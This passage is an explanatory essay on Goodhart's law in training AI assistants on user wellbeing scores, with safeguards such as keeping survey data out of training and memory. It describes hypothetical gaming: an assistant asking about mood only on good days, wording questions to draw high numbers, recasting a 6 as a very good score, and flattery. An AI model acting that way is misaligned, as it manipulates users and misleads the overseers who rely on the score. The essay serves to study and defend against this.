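A measure that works well while nobody acts on it can fail once somebody tries to increase it, a problem often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. So even if one of these methods produces a wellbeing score that tends to be higher when people are better off, the score may become less accurate once the assistant is trained to raise it.

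An assistant that chooses when to ask about the woman's mood can raise her average answer without improving her mood. If training rewards high answers, the assistant may end up asking only after cheerful messages. If her mood averages 50 out of 100, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 15, asking only on the better half of her days would raise her average answer to about 62. The assistant could also learn to ask in a way that encourages a high number, or to tell users that a 6 is a very good score.

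Choosing among finished versions has a similar effect. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of its assistant. Each changes users' wellbeing a little, with a standard deviation of 1 point across versions, and also changes how they answer the questions, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The score is the sum of the two. The version with the highest score will on average be about 5.6 points above the typical one, but only about 1.1 of those points are better wellbeing, and the other 4.5 come from changes in how people answer. In this example, choosing the highest score still improves wellbeing on average. It would no longer do so if the replies that most improved people's answers also made their lives worse, as could happen with flattery.

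Combining a score with other goals may reduce the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, which predicts how good a reply is and supplies the reward in training. It was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so it wasn't based on thumbs-up ratings alone. They created 360 conversations likely to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as Claude's replies were without selection. The preference model therefore didn't favour such replies, as users apparently do, but it didn't discourage them either.

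### Keeping the evaluation out of training

A company can protect a wellbeing measure by never training on it. A separate team would ask a random sample of users how they are and keep the answers out of the training data and the assistant's memory. Training could still raise the score by accident, but it could not directly reinforce tricks that raise it. If approval kept rising while this score fell, the company would have a clear warning.

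The survey answers must stay out of the AI system's memory as well as its training data. If the woman tells the survey team that she is lonely and her answer ends up in her user profile, the evaluation has become another way of tracking her and can change the replies she gets. Emergencies have to be an exception. Someone who reports a risk of suicide in a survey needs help, even if helping spoils the data.

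The main drawback of not training an assistant on how users are doing a month later is that it can't learn from the best evidence about what helps people. The company will probably train it on something worse, such as whether users liked the reply. One compromise is to train on one measure of wellbeing and evaluate with different ones. For example, a company might train on users' answers to a question the assistant asks the next day, then evaluate with an outside researcher's questionnaire and evidence that doesn't depend on self-report, such as sleep data. A trick that raises the first measure is then less likely to raise the others too.

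A company can also select for the evaluation score without training on the data, by launching whichever version scores best, as in the example with 100 versions. This selection would be weaker if the company used the score only to block versions that do clearly worse than the current one. The company would gain less from each evaluation, but the measure should stay useful for longer.

This protection also doesn't help if the assistant has already changed how users judge themselves. People who have heard for months that a 6 is a very good score will apply that standard in any survey, whoever runs it. To detect this, the company would still need a comparison group whose assistant never told them this, and some evidence other than users' own ratings.
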